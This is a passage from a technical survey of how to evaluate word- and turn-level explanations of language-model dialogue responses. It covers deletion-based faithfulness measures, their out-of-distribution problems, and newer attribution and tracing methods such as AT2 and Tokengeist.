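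A necessity of 1 means that removing the selected words has no effect, but sufficiency has no such reference value. A sufficiency of 5 is twice the original perplexity in this example, but it would be excellent for a response that had a perplexity of 12 with the full message.

### The LERG results on DailyDialog

In 2021, Tuan and colleagues applied these measures to their two DailyDialog models, a GPT model and DialoGPT, which its developers had already trained on online conversations. The models had test perplexities of 12.35 and 11.83. Both are very small compared with today's assistants, so the results are of historical interest.

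The comparison included attention, gradients, LIME, randomly chosen words and two forms of the Shapley value. The form called Shapley-w drops the Shapley weights, so it differs from LERG_S mainly in using probabilities instead of their logarithms. Every method that altered the message used the same number of samples.

| Comparison | Gain in necessity | Gain in sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| LERG_S over Shapley-w | 12.8% | 5.1% |
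| LERG_L over LIME | 2.2% | 3.4% |

Statistical tests of LERG_L against LIME and of LERG_S against the Shapley value gave *p*-values below 0.001, and the results hardly changed across runs with different random starts. On necessity, Shapley-w also did better than LERG_L. Tuan and colleagues suspect that the regressions behind LERG_L and LIME did not reach their best solutions. Even with an exact fit, LERG_L would rank the message words for each response token in the same order as LIME, so a large gain over LIME was unlikely.

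LERG_S shows a larger gain partly because of how the test is designed. Both measures average the log-probabilities of the human reply, and LERG_S scores are differences in those same log-probabilities. Shapley-w uses plain probabilities, which give little weight to the unlikely tokens that can dominate the perplexity. The result confirms that LERG_S estimates what its designers intended, but it is weaker evidence that using logarithms explains the model more faithfully.

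LERG_S also outperformed the Shapley value on PersonaChat, a set of casual conversations, and on XSum, a dataset for summarising news articles.

### Why fewer words can predict a reply better

The words that LERG_S selected sometimes gave the human reply a lower perplexity than the full message. On PersonaChat and XSum, perplexity fell as the share of kept words grew, then rose again as the remaining words were added back. Tuan and colleagues conclude that LERG_S finds the most relevant words and leaves out those that make the model less certain. Perplexity reached its minimum with a smaller share of words on these two datasets than on DailyDialog, and they think this may be because the inputs contain fewer key terms.

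A simpler reason this can happen is that the extractor has access to the reply. Suppose the message is "Would you like tea or coffee?" and the person in the dataset answered "Coffee please". The model might give "Coffee" a probability of 0.4 with the whole message and 0.7 without *tea*. *Tea* then gets a negative score, the extractor leaves it out of the rationale, and the perplexity drops. If the person had answered "Tea please", the extractor would have left out *coffee* instead.

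Shortening the messages this way requires knowing the reply, so the lower perplexity doesn't mean that the model would predict replies better from shortened messages. Leaving out *tea* also weakens the explanation, because the word influenced the model's prediction and a user who sees only the rationale won't learn that the message offered an alternative.

### What people could guess from the selected words

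Tuan and colleagues also tested whether people could make sense of the selected words. They sampled 200 conversations whose message had at least ten tokens, and showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk only the top 20% of the words, with gaps for the rest. The workers chose among four replies: the real one, two from other conversations and one from elsewhere in the same conversation. In the example from the instructions, "What would the roses cost me?" becomes *roses cost*, and the correct reply is "They are only $20 a dozen."

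Three workers answered each question for each method, which makes 600 judgements per method. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Method | Correct replies | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LERG_S | 56.03% | 3.35 |
| Shapley-w | 53.65% | 3.20 |
| LERG_L | 47.97% | 3.24 |
| LIME | 46.37% | 3.26 |
| Gradient | 42.52% | 2.97 |
| Random words | 36.15% | 3.00 |
| Attention | 34.75% | 2.81 |

Workers picked the right reply 56% of the time when they saw the words selected by LERG_S and 36% of the time when they saw randomly chosen words, so the selection added about 20 percentage points. Tuan and colleagues instead compare the 56% with the 25% expected from blind guessing, a difference of 31 points. That is the wrong baseline, because a few random words often reveal the topic, which is enough to rule out replies from unrelated conversations. The words with the most attention were no more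 useful than random ones.

The order at the top of the table is much less certain. If all the judgements are independent, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 2.9 points. LERG_S leads Shapley-w by only 2.4 points, and LERG_L leads LIME by 1.6. Tuan and colleagues call the lead of LERG_S significant, but the main text and appendix report tests only for the perplexity measures, not for the user study. Three workers judged each conversation, so their answers are probably not independent, which would increase the uncertainty. Comparing the methods within each conversation could reduce it, since every method used the same conversations.

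The workers also seem to have answered quickly. For each question, they had to consider four replies and rate their confidence, and the appendix gives an estimate of 30 seconds for five questions, or six seconds each.

Even a large, clear lead would be weak evidence of faithfulness, because the study measures how much a person can learn about the reply from the words. In "What do you mean it doesn't matter?", the words *mean*, *doesn't* and *matter* would probably help a worker more than *What* and *you*, even though *What* and *you* influenced the model, so a study like this would favor the unfaithful rationale.

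### Distractors that should not matter

A better test of faithfulness uses inputs containing words that the researchers already know are irrelevant. Vafa and colleagues built two such tests for greedy rationalization, one in language modelling and one in translation. None of their experiments involved dialogue. They compared the greedy search with three gradient-based and three attention-based rankings, in each case adding words in order of score until the model's top prediction was the original token. Every rationale was therefore sufficient by construction, so sufficiency could not distinguish the methods.

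The first test used the word-pair prompts for GPT-2, which each contain an irrelevant remark. In the prompt about landing in Japan, a bracketed remark about a dream comes before the final words, "I was staying in the capital," which GPT-2 completes with *Tokyo*. Vafa and colleagues used only prompts for which GPT-2 made the same prediction with and without the remark. The table shows the rationales' average length and the share that contained no word from the remark.

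| Method | Length, after fine-tuning on fragments | No distractor words | Length, original GPT-2 | No distractor words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 22.5 | 6% | 24.8 | 8% |
| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 13% | 20.1 | 3% |
| Attention, all layers | 14.5 | 2% | 19.5 | 2% |
| Greedy search | 7.1 | 43% | 13.1 | 30% |

Practically all the rationales contained the crucial word, such as *Japan*, but a method that selects 20 or 30 words before it stops is likely to include that word anyway. Short rationales have an advantage on the distractor test because they have fewer chances to include an irrelevant word. But length alone can't explain the greedy result. The Japan prompt has 35 words, and 15 of them belong to the remark. A seven-word rationale made up of *Japan*, *capital* and five other words chosen at random would avoid the remark only about 4% of the time.

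Still, 57% of the greedy rationales contained at least one word that the prediction didn't need, so a person who read a greedy rationale as a list of causes would more often than not mistake an unneeded word for a cause.

The second test used a German–English translation model. Vafa and colleagues had it translate sentences separately, then joined random pairs of sentences and joined their translations in the same order. The rationale for a word in one translation should not contain words from the other sentence or its translation. Greedy rationales contained an average of 0.12 stray words from the German side and 0.12 from the English side, compared with 0.40 and 0.44 for the next best method, which used the size of the gradient. On the German side, 9% of greedy rationales contained at least one stray word, compared with 6% for the gradient method, but those greedy rationales had fewer stray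 words on average.

Researchers could adapt the same test to dialogue by placing an unrelated exchange before a message and checking whether the rationale includes words from that exchange. As in the original test, selecting such words would not prove the extractor wrong, because the model may have used them to generate its response.

### Comparing greedy rationales with human choices

Vafa and colleagues also collected human rationales for 107 passages from Lambada, a set of story extracts whose last word is hard to guess without the wider context. One person saw the whole passage and ranked 15 words by how much they would help someone guess the last word. A second person saw these words one at a time, in that order, and guessed after each. The words revealed before the first correct guess formed the human rationale, which averaged six words.

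The procedure gives a human counterpart to the smallest sufficient subset without relying on people's opinions about which words look important. A second pair of people repeated the task for 15% of the passages, or about 16. Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.63. This is substantial agreement, but from a small sample.

In the next table, overlap is the number of words in both rationales divided by the number in either.

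| Method | Length | Overlap with human rationale | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 60.2 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Attention, last layer | 54.6 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Attention, all layers | 48.7 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Greedy search | 17.9 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Greedy search agreed best with the words people chose, but mainly because it stopped sooner. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the first five tokens, the average of all attention layers agreed better. A translation test had a similar outcome on 500 sentence pairs in which people had marked the corresponding German and English words. The greedy rationales overlapped most with those marks and were about half as long as the others, but the first German word that greedy search chose was correct 64% of the time, compared with 66% for the attention average.

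These comparisons measure plausibility. They suggest that greedy search stops selecting words at a good point, which matters to anyone reading the result, but they don't show that GPT-2 used the same words as people.

### The problem of unfamiliar text

The main objection to the perplexity measures is that removing words produces text unlike the model's training data. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of "This movie is great", which becomes the ungrammatical "This movie great" when *is* is removed. If a reply becomes less likely after such a deletion, the reason may be that the missing word mattered or that the model handles ungrammatical text badly.

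Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this version of the objection is too weak. They point out that, for one particular trained model, removing the words clearly caused the prediction to change. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned about the words from its data. Training does not teach a model how to handle text with words removed, so its output for such text depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers from which training started.

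One example is a classifier trained to rate single words as positive or negative. To test a word's importance, we replace it with a mask token. That token was not in the training data for this task, so the classifier's output for it is largely arbitrary, and the word's importance score depends on that output.

The method of removal also affects the results. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words from texts in five ways and measured how far a classifier's accuracy fell. With film-review sentences and a BERT model, setting the words' numerical representations to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than replacing the words with a mask token. Tuan and colleagues delete the words and close the gaps, so their perplexities might have been different with another removal method.

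Broken text tends to make any reply less likely, which raises perplexity on both tests. This makes the extractor look better on necessity but usually worse on sufficiency. Broken text can't easily explain the low perplexities that LERG_S reached with a few words, so in this respect its sufficiency results are more convincing than its larger gains in necessity.

How unfamiliar the shortened text is depends heavily on the model. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) compared two versions of Gemma, a two-billion-parameter language model, one fine-tuned to classify texts and the other tuned to follow instructions. They counted an altered sentence as unfamiliar if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The table shows the share of unfamiliar sentences as a range across three methods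 for choosing the words.

| Treatment of the important words | Fine-tuned classifier | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Blocked from the model's attention | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Rewritten by another language model (Pythia) | 0.4–1.3% | 1.3–2.6% |

Today's assistants resemble the second model, so the objection is probably more serious for them than for models fine-tuned on a single kind of text, like the ones in the LERG experiments. This is a guess, because these sentences came from film reviews and the fine-tuned model was a classifier.

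### Random baselines, retraining and rewriting

One reply to the objection is to remove random words as well. Random deletions also break the text, so any extra damage from removing the selected words should be due to the words themselves. Tuan and colleagues include this baseline, and it does control for the number of words removed.

The deletion test doesn't control for how badly a deletion breaks the text. Removing *today* from the coffee question leaves a normal sentence, but removing *the* doesn't. LERG also finds its words through deletion, so if deleting a word disrupts the model by breaking the grammar, that word gets a high score and then does well on the test for the same reason. Results from Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh suggest this is a real risk. In the instruction-tuned model, erasing the words ranked highest by gradients made 20% of the sentences unfamiliar to the model, compared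 with 81% for words ranked by KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. However, KernelSHAP may also have needed to erase more words.

LERG computes its scores from messages that keep at least half of their words. This limit on deletions offers only partial protection because the sufficiency test with *k* = 20 removes 80% of the words, leaving messages much more broken than those used to compute the scores.

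Another reply is to train the model on incomplete texts, as Vafa and colleagues did to make GPT-2 compatible. Hase and colleagues, who arrived at the same idea independently, added a shortened copy of each training text, keeping 5% to 50% of its words. Their classifiers lost only 0.7 points of accuracy on average and became much more robust to missing words.

This training changed the test results substantially. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short documents, removing the words that a random search found most necessary lowered the classifier's confidence by 56 points before the training and by only 32 points afterwards. On a set of sentence pairs, the classifier had been slightly more confident with a few well-chosen words than with the whole text, but after the training it was 15 points less confident with the few words. Much of the apparent quality of the earlier explanations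 therefore came from how the models treated broken text. Hase and colleagues warn against treating better explanation scores as a reason to prefer the original models.

The random search in these experiments tries up to about a thousand random selections and keeps the one with the best score. On sufficiency, it beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons. An extractor can therefore do well on these measures by trying many selections, without any analysis of how the model works.

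In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) dramatically raised a classifier's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores without changing its predictions or explanations for normal texts. They could do this because the scores depend on how the model behaves on shortened texts, and a developer can change that behavior separately. Comparing two dialogue models by these scores would have the same weakness, since one model could score higher without having better explanations.

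Retraining removes much of the unfamiliarity, but the explanation then applies to the retrained model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh leave the model unchanged and keep the text fluent. They mask the highest-ranked 10% of the words and have a second language model fill the gaps to try to change the prediction, say from positive to negative. If the prediction stays the same, they mask another 10%, continuing up to half of the text. With a faithful ranking, the prediction should flip after fewer changes.

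On film-review sentences, rankings by the size of the gradient required masking 33.5% of the words on average, compared with 44.6% for random rankings. KernelSHAP was hardly better than random, at 44.1%. LERG_S may have the same weakness because it also builds on the Shapley value, though KernelSHAP's poor result may be due to the small number of samples it typically uses. Dialogue has no opposite label to aim for. A researcher could instead choose a second response and look for the changes to the message that turn "I don't know" into "I'm sorry", but the result would depend on the response chosen.

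### Measures for current language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 apply similar tests to larger models and longer outputs. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that an earlier measure wrongly favors extractors that give every word a high score. The measure keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score, sets the other words' representations to zero, and calculates how much the model's next-token predictions change. Higher scores therefore keep more of the text. On long film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while several gradient methods kept about 20. The random scores got a better sufficiency result (0.132) than any of those gradient methods (at most 0.089) only because the model received more text.

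Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of an extractor's scores to the same power, chosen so that the new scores average a fixed target. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5, and squaring them lowers the average to 0.41. Every extractor then keeps the same expected share of the text.

One study tested eight extractors on a Llama model and a Mistral model, each with seven or eight billion parameters. Two of the five datasets involved generated text, one with short biographies and the other with answers to questions about stories. On these two datasets, all eight extractors beat random scores on sufficiency for both models. The necessity results were much less consistent. For one model, five of the eight extractors did worse than random scores on the biographies.

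Most extractors also beat random scores only at targets above 0.5, which for sufficiency means keeping more than half of the text. Tuan and colleagues showed their workers only 20%. Huang and Chan can't say whether the models need that much context or whether the extractors put the top words in the wrong order. Their correction makes comparisons between extractors fairer, but they acknowledge that the altered inputs may still differ from natural text.

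The best extractor also varies by model. *Noiser* (2025) compares extractors on six language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, gradients multiplied by the input scored 0.59 for faithfulness, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, scored 0.19. On the smallest Qwen2 model, the gradient method scored 0.21 and SHAP scored 0.49. The lead of LERG_S on two models from 2021 is therefore weak evidence about which extractor would suit a current assistant.

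*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tests the whole ranking without having to choose *k*. It removes the prompt's sentences one at a time, starting with the most important, and records the probability of the output after each step. If the ranking is good, the probability falls early and the area under the curve is small. However, the test replaces the removed sentences with end-of-text tokens, and a prompt full of these is unnatural.

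*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests selections without using probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models. The model writes one new text from the selected sentences alone and another from the remaining sentences, and a second model judges whether each text supports the original output sentence. If the selection is good, only the text written from it should support that sentence. In practice, the other text often supports it quite well too, because a language model can write plausible text from what it learned in training.

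Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, consider this one of several reasons to distrust deletion tests for large language models. Their paper is an opinion piece about free-text explanations, but the criticisms apply to selected words too. Removing every word that expresses a sentiment may not stop a model from detecting it. Deleting a comma can change an answer, and an odd-looking prompt can make a model refuse. They also object that the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. This matters less for the perplexity measures, which hold one response fixed and so avoid the randomness of sampling.

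A harder problem arises when the model has memorized the answer. Suppose a user gives an assistant an article about Marie Curie and asks when she was born, and the assistant answers 1867. If the model already knows the date, removing the sentence that contains it barely changes the probability of the answer, so the necessity score stays near 1. The score correctly indicates that the model didn't need the sentence. But the model may still have taken the date from the article, and deleting the sentence can't show whether it did.

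## Explaining responses in long conversations with large language models

Importance scores and deletion tests both require many runs of the model, so they take a lot of computation on long inputs. Removing one token at a time from a 20-token message takes 21 runs, one with the whole message and one for each removed token. A 20,000-token transcript needs 20,001 runs, and each run processes about a thousand times as much text, so the total work is about a million times greater. Testing every pair of tokens would take 190 runs for the message and about 200 million for the transcript.

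*Tokengeist* reports that 64 runs of a seven-billion-parameter model took 25.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for customer-service conversations averaging about 7,000 tokens. At that speed, removing every token in turn would take about 47 minutes for a single response. For a 20,000-token transcript, it would take more than six hours, even if the time per run grew only in proportion to the length. A search such as JoPA doesn't score every token, but 50 or 100 swaps would cover very little of such a transcript.

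Researchers therefore usually score sentences or whole turns. At 25 tokens per sentence, a 20,000-token transcript has 800 sentences, so removing them one at a time takes 801 runs. The customer-service conversations averaged 27 turns, so removing one turn at a time would take only 28 runs. However, these scores are less detailed. If a user writes "Book the early train and get me a window seat", a score for the sentence can't show whether *early* or *window* led to the response.

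ContextCite, an earlier method for attributing responses to supplied text, runs the language model 64 times, however long the text is. Each time it removes about half of the sentences at random, and it then fits a linear model to the results, much as LIME does. This works only if most sentences have no influence. In one of the datasets in *Tokengeist*, the median conversation had 77 sentences, which means estimating 77 scores from 64 measurements.

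### Learning to predict the effect of deletion

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, replace most of these runs with a single round of training. Their method, AT2, uses the model's attention weights to predict the effect of deletion. Average attention is an unreliable guide to importance, but each of a transformer's many attention heads has its own weights over the earlier tokens, and some heads may be more informative than others. In one example, the small model Phi-3.5-mini listed a kicker's field goals from a report of an American football game as 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head gave high weights to those three numbers in the report, while two others gave high weights to apparently unrelated words.

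AT2 learns how far to rely on each head. Let *a*_ℓh(*s*) be the total weight that head *h* in layer ℓ gives to the tokens of a sentence *s*, averaged over the tokens of the response. The sentence's score is

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where θ_ℓh is the learned coefficient for that head. The table shows an invented case with two heads, whose coefficients are 0.9 and 0.05.

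| Sentence | Weight from head 1 | Weight from head 2 | Average | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.545 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.095 |

The average ranks B first because it weights both heads equally, while AT2 ranks A first because it has learned that head 2 predicts little about the effect of deletion.

The coefficients come from measured deletions:

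1. Take a training example and remove each token of the source text with probability one half, by blocking the model's attention to it.
2. Measure the probability of a sentence from the model's original response.
3. Add up the current scores of the tokens that remain, and use the total as a prediction.
4. After many such deletions, adjust the coefficients so that the predictions rise and fall with the measured probabilities.

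Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each, which takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Explaining a new response then takes less than half the time of one run, even when the program has to recompute the attention weights. A method that needs 32 runs per response would reach the same total after about 2,000 responses. AT2 therefore suits a developer with many conversations to examine, but not someone investigating a single bad answer, unless trained coefficients for that model already exist.

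One test of AT2's accuracy removed the five highest-scoring tokens or sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. Another made random deletions and checked whether the scores ranked the effects correctly. On both measures, AT2 did better than average attention and gradients, and about as well as methods that made dozens or hundreds of deletions for every response. It did well even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

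The tests covered summaries of news articles, questions about documents, and answers that followed a model's written reasoning, but no conversations. The longest source texts had at most 20,000 characters, or roughly 5,000 tokens, so accuracy on much longer transcripts is uncertain. AT2 also has an advantage over attention and gradients because its training uses the same kind of deletion as the evaluation. If part of a deletion's effect comes from giving the model unfamiliar input, AT2 learns to predict that part too. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's results for blocked attention suggest this is a real concern for instruction-tuned models.

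### Averaging a token out instead of deleting it

In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) avoid broken text by never leaving a gap. They replace a prompt token with every other token in the vocabulary and average the results, giving more weight to replacements that fit the rest of the prompt. If *x* is the prompt and *y* the response, the score of token *i* is

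$$A_i = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{w} P(w \mid x_{-i})\; P(y \mid x_{i \to w})}$$

Here *x*₋ᵢ is the prompt with the identity of token *i* unknown, and *x*_{i→w} is the prompt with token *w* in that position. The denominator is the probability a compatible model would give to the response given *x*₋ᵢ. Shilpika and colleagues calculate it from an ordinary model's predictions on complete texts, without fine-tuning the model on fragments.

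A language model predicts a token only from the tokens before it, so it doesn't directly provide *P*(*w* | *x*₋ᵢ), which also depends on the tokens after the gap. Bayes' rule supplies the missing probability:

$$P(w \mid x_{-i}) \propto P(w \mid \text{earlier tokens}) \times P(\text{later tokens} \mid \text{earlier tokens}, w)$$

Suppose the prompt is "Good morning everyone" and the middle word can only be *morning*, with probability 0.6 after *Good*, or *night*, with probability 0.4. The model gives *everyone* a probability of 0.02 after "Good morning" and 0.01 after "Good night". The products are 0.012 and 0.004, so given both neighbors, *morning* has probability 0.75 and *night* 0.25. If the response "Hello" has probability 0.8 with *morning* and 0.1 with *night*, the average is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625. The score of *morning* is ln(0.8/0.625) ≈ 0.25. If the user had written *night*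 instead, its score for the same response would be ln(0.1/0.625) ≈ −1.83. A negative score means that the response would be more likely, on average, if the token were hidden from the model.

One such score helped improve a prompt that consisted of a passage about the Cassini space probe, labeled "Passage", and a question about its launch date, labeled "Question". A Llama model with about one billion parameters gave a muddled response that started with "1997?" and continued with a remark about declarative sentences. The model processed "Passage" as two tokens, and the second, *age*, had a negative score. The replacements that were more likely under the model included *entence*, as in "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence", the model gave the answer, 1997, more coherently.

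They also replaced each token with its most likely alternatives and generated new responses. Replacing high-scoring tokens left the original response intact less often than replacing tokens with scores near zero. This agrees with the method but is hardly independent evidence, because the score already measures how replacements change the probability of the original response. In a comparison with five other methods, including LIME and gradient scores, the new score was usually the best or close to it on measures including sufficiency and necessity. That comparison covered only six models and seven short prompts, and all the models in the study had fewer than two billion parameters.

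The full method requires too much computation for long conversations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the model would have to process a million altered prompts for a 20-token prompt and a billion for a 20,000-token transcript. Shilpika and colleagues suggest averaging over only the most likely replacements, which would greatly reduce the computation, but they have not yet tested this.

Repetition can also hide a token's importance. In their experiments, most tokens with scores near zero were easy to guess from the rest of the prompt. In a long conversation, an order number may appear in four turns, so the model can recover any one copy from the other three. Each copy would then score near zero, even if the response depended entirely on the number. Leave-one-out deletion has the same weakness.

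### Why a single pass can stop at a summary

Repetition in a conversation often has a direction, because the assistant restates what the user told it and then works from its own version. Suppose a conversation has three turns before the response:

- **Turn 1, user:** "My sister is coming to dinner and she can't have dairy."
- **Turn 2, assistant:** "I'll plan a vegan meal. How long do you have?"
- **Turn 3, user:** "About half an hour."

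The assistant then responds "Try a tofu curry". The table gives invented probabilities for *tofu* when the model receives different turns.

| Turns the model receives | Probability of *tofu* |
|---|---|
| all three | 0.30 |
| without turn 1 | 0.29 |
| without turn 2 | 0.06 |
| without turn 3 | 0.28 |
| without turns 1 and 2 | 0.01 |

Removing turn 1 barely changes the probability, because *vegan* still appears in turn 2. Leave-one-out deletion gives turn 1 a log score of only 0.03 and turn 2 a score of 1.61. A rationale containing only the highest-scoring turn would show the user the word *vegan*, which the user never wrote.

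The explanation is accurate but incomplete. The model probably did rely on *vegan*, but the explanation leaves out the user's remark about dairy, which led the assistant to write that word. Deletion misses this influence because it keeps turn 2 fixed, although the assistant would have written a different turn 2 if turn 1 had been different. LERG has a similar limit because it keeps the earlier response tokens fixed.

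Averaging over subsets helps only partly. With turn 3 kept in place, the Shapley value gives log scores of 0.91 for turn 1 and 2.49 for turn 2. Turn 1 now gets some credit because, without turn 2, it would have made *tofu* more likely. The scores still can't show that turn 1 affected the response through turn 2, where "no dairy" mistakenly became "vegan".

A second step solves the problem by explaining *vegan* as well. Suppose the probability of *vegan* in turn 2 is 0.20 with turn 1 as input and 0.002 without it. Turn 1 then has a log score of 4.6 for *vegan*, and the full explanation runs from *tofu* to *vegan* to *can't have dairy*.

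### Tracing a response back turn by turn

*Tokengeist* automates this second step. A user selects a passage of an assistant turn to explain, and the program works backwards:

1. It scores every earlier sentence for its influence on the passage, gives each turn the score of its best sentence, and keeps the three highest-scoring turns.
2. If one of these turns comes from the user or the system instructions, the trace stops there.
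3. If the turn is the result of a tool, such as a database search, the trace moves to the assistant turn that called the tool.
4. If the turn comes from the assistant, the program explains that whole turn in the same way, using only the turns before it.
5. After at most eight steps, it removes weak links. From each turn, it keeps only links that score at least 85% as high as the strongest one.

Any scoring method can supply the sentence scores in step 1. The result is a graph of turns in which several branches may lead to the same source.

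In one airline conversation, the assistant promised that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". A single pass put the most weight on the preceding tool result, which confirmed the cancellation but didn't mention insurance. The full trace went back to an earlier assistant turn about eligibility, and from there to the customer's health reason and the booking record the assistant had found through the customer's user ID, which listed the insurance.

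The accompanying benchmark has 3,970 target passages in 685 conversations, 109 from ConFETTI and 576 from TauBench. In both datasets, assistants call tools to do tasks such as booking hotels or exchanging purchases. The longest chain from a passage to its source averages 3.6 links in ConFETTI and 6.9 in TauBench. The next table shows source recall, the percentage of original sources that a method finds, averaged over four models of up to eight billion parameters. AttnTrace averages attention over 30 random samples of the text, and text similarity compares the meaning of sentences without using the dialogue model.

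| Scoring method | ConFETTI, single pass | ConFETTI, traced | TauBench, single pass | TauBench, traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 33.7 | 91.9 | 15.4 | 86.9 |
| AT2 | 39.1 | 92.5 | 19.9 | 86.2 |
| AttnTrace | 46.8 | 86.6 | 28.1 | 64.8 |
| ContextCite | 39.1 | 83.9 | 24.0 | 78.2 |
| Text similarity | 58.5 | 80.7 | 39.8 | 76.5 |

The paper's main result is that, with average attention, tracing raises source recall from 11–38% in a single pass to 82–94%, across four models and two datasets. Other methods did better than average attention in a single pass, but tracing still improved each of them substantially.

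Some of this gain comes from the test's design, because a method that returns more turns will usually find more sources. A single pass returns at most three turns and can't follow links, while the traced graphs had about 18 turns on average in TauBench, where a whole conversation averages 27. However, tracing also improved the F1 score for links, which penalizes wrong ones. With average attention, this score rose from 38.4 to 70.3 on ConFETTI and from 18.8 to 52.5 on TauBench. The fixed rule for tool results accounted for over half of that improvement on ConFETTI and about a third on TauBench.

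Single passes might also miss early sources because they are far away. *Tokengeist* separates the effects of distance and the number of links. Among ConFETTI sources at most four turns from the response, a single pass with average attention found 65% of those one link away and 30% of those two or three links away. Among sources one link away, it found only 32% of those at least ten turns away. Distance therefore seems to matter about as much as two extra links. The paper claims that links matter far more, but that claim relies on the rare sources that are at least four links and at most four turns away. Tracing found about 90% of ConFETTI sources regardless of distance or the number of links.

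A more basic limit is that the benchmark's labels record where information appears in the transcript, which may differ from what the dialogue model used. Four GPT models read the transcripts and labeled where each passage came from, and the final labels mostly follow a majority vote. Three of the paper's authors reviewed an early set of 100 graphs and accepted 95 as correct or nearly correct. Text similarity measures nothing about the model, yet with tracing it finds about 80% of the sources. High source recall is therefore better evidence of a plausible history than of a faithful explanation.

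In the main TauBench experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations and other models supplied the attention weights. The method can therefore be used with commercial assistants whose internals are closed, but it explains how a second model processes the transcript, not how the assistant wrote it. As a check, the researchers had two of the models that supplied attention weights rewrite the assistant turns and then trace their own text. For Llama, tracing raised source recall from 31.3% to 89.3% on the rewritten TauBench conversations. This result covers only passages where Llama had reproduced the whole chain, and those chains were shorter than usual.

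For rationale extraction, the method is much better at finding the right turn than the right words. With average attention, its F1 score for overlap with the labeled wording was 46.9 on ConFETTI and 35.6 on TauBench. Scoring individual words instead of sentences made average attention worse, probably because single punctuation marks and function words can receive very high weights. Tracing a passage on TauBench took about 1.2 seconds with average attention, compared with 70 seconds with ContextCite. The method has not been tested on ordinary conversations without tools.

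### Replacing the assistant's earlier turns

Tracing treats the assistant's earlier turns as steps between the user's words and the response. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how much those turns affect the final response. They gave five models 627 tasks, such as writing code, querying a database or solving a math problem, and revealed the requirements over several turns. They then replayed each conversation with the same user messages but replaced every assistant turn before the last with "Acknowledged". The model wrote a new final response, which the researchers scored for correctness.

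Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to external functions and fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, possibly because earlier drafts of the code were useful. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the replacement corrected 303 of 595 failures and turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

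Replacing the turns with a single word also shortens the conversation, which could have helped by itself. To test this, Li and colleagues compared the single word with a version that repeated it until each turn had its original length. In 264 conversations, the gains were almost identical, at 0.069 and 0.068. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, although a turn made of one repeated word isn't normal either.

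To find out which turns mattered, researchers replaced one assistant turn at a time and had the model regenerate all its later turns. They did this for 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received all the requirements at once. In 63.7% of these conversations, replacing at least one turn improved the final score. On average, 57.6% of replacements within a conversation left the score unchanged, 31.5% raised it and 10.8% lowered it. A turn's distance from the end of the conversation made almost no difference.

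The 63.7% figure probably overstates the influence of individual turns. The researchers chose conversations that had gone badly and tried about six replacements in each, so random variation between runs would tend to look like improvement. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. An unchanged score is also weak evidence that a turn had no influence, since the wording of the response may have changed.

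Even so, the results are a strong reason to let rationales include the assistant's earlier words as well as the user's. If an assistant's wrong assumption in turn 2 makes its answer in turn 8 wrong, the user's messages may contain no trace of the error. A rationale chosen only from those messages would still contain some words, and the user might conclude that their wording had caused the problem. The explanation should also make clear who wrote the selected words.

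Attention may not be enough to find the turns that made an answer worse. In Qwen3-14B, the only model whose internals Li and colleagues examined, the amount of attention to an assistant turn did not distinguish turns whose replacement improved the score from those whose replacement changed nothing. Tracing with average attention could therefore reconstruct a sensible history and still miss the turn that caused the problem.

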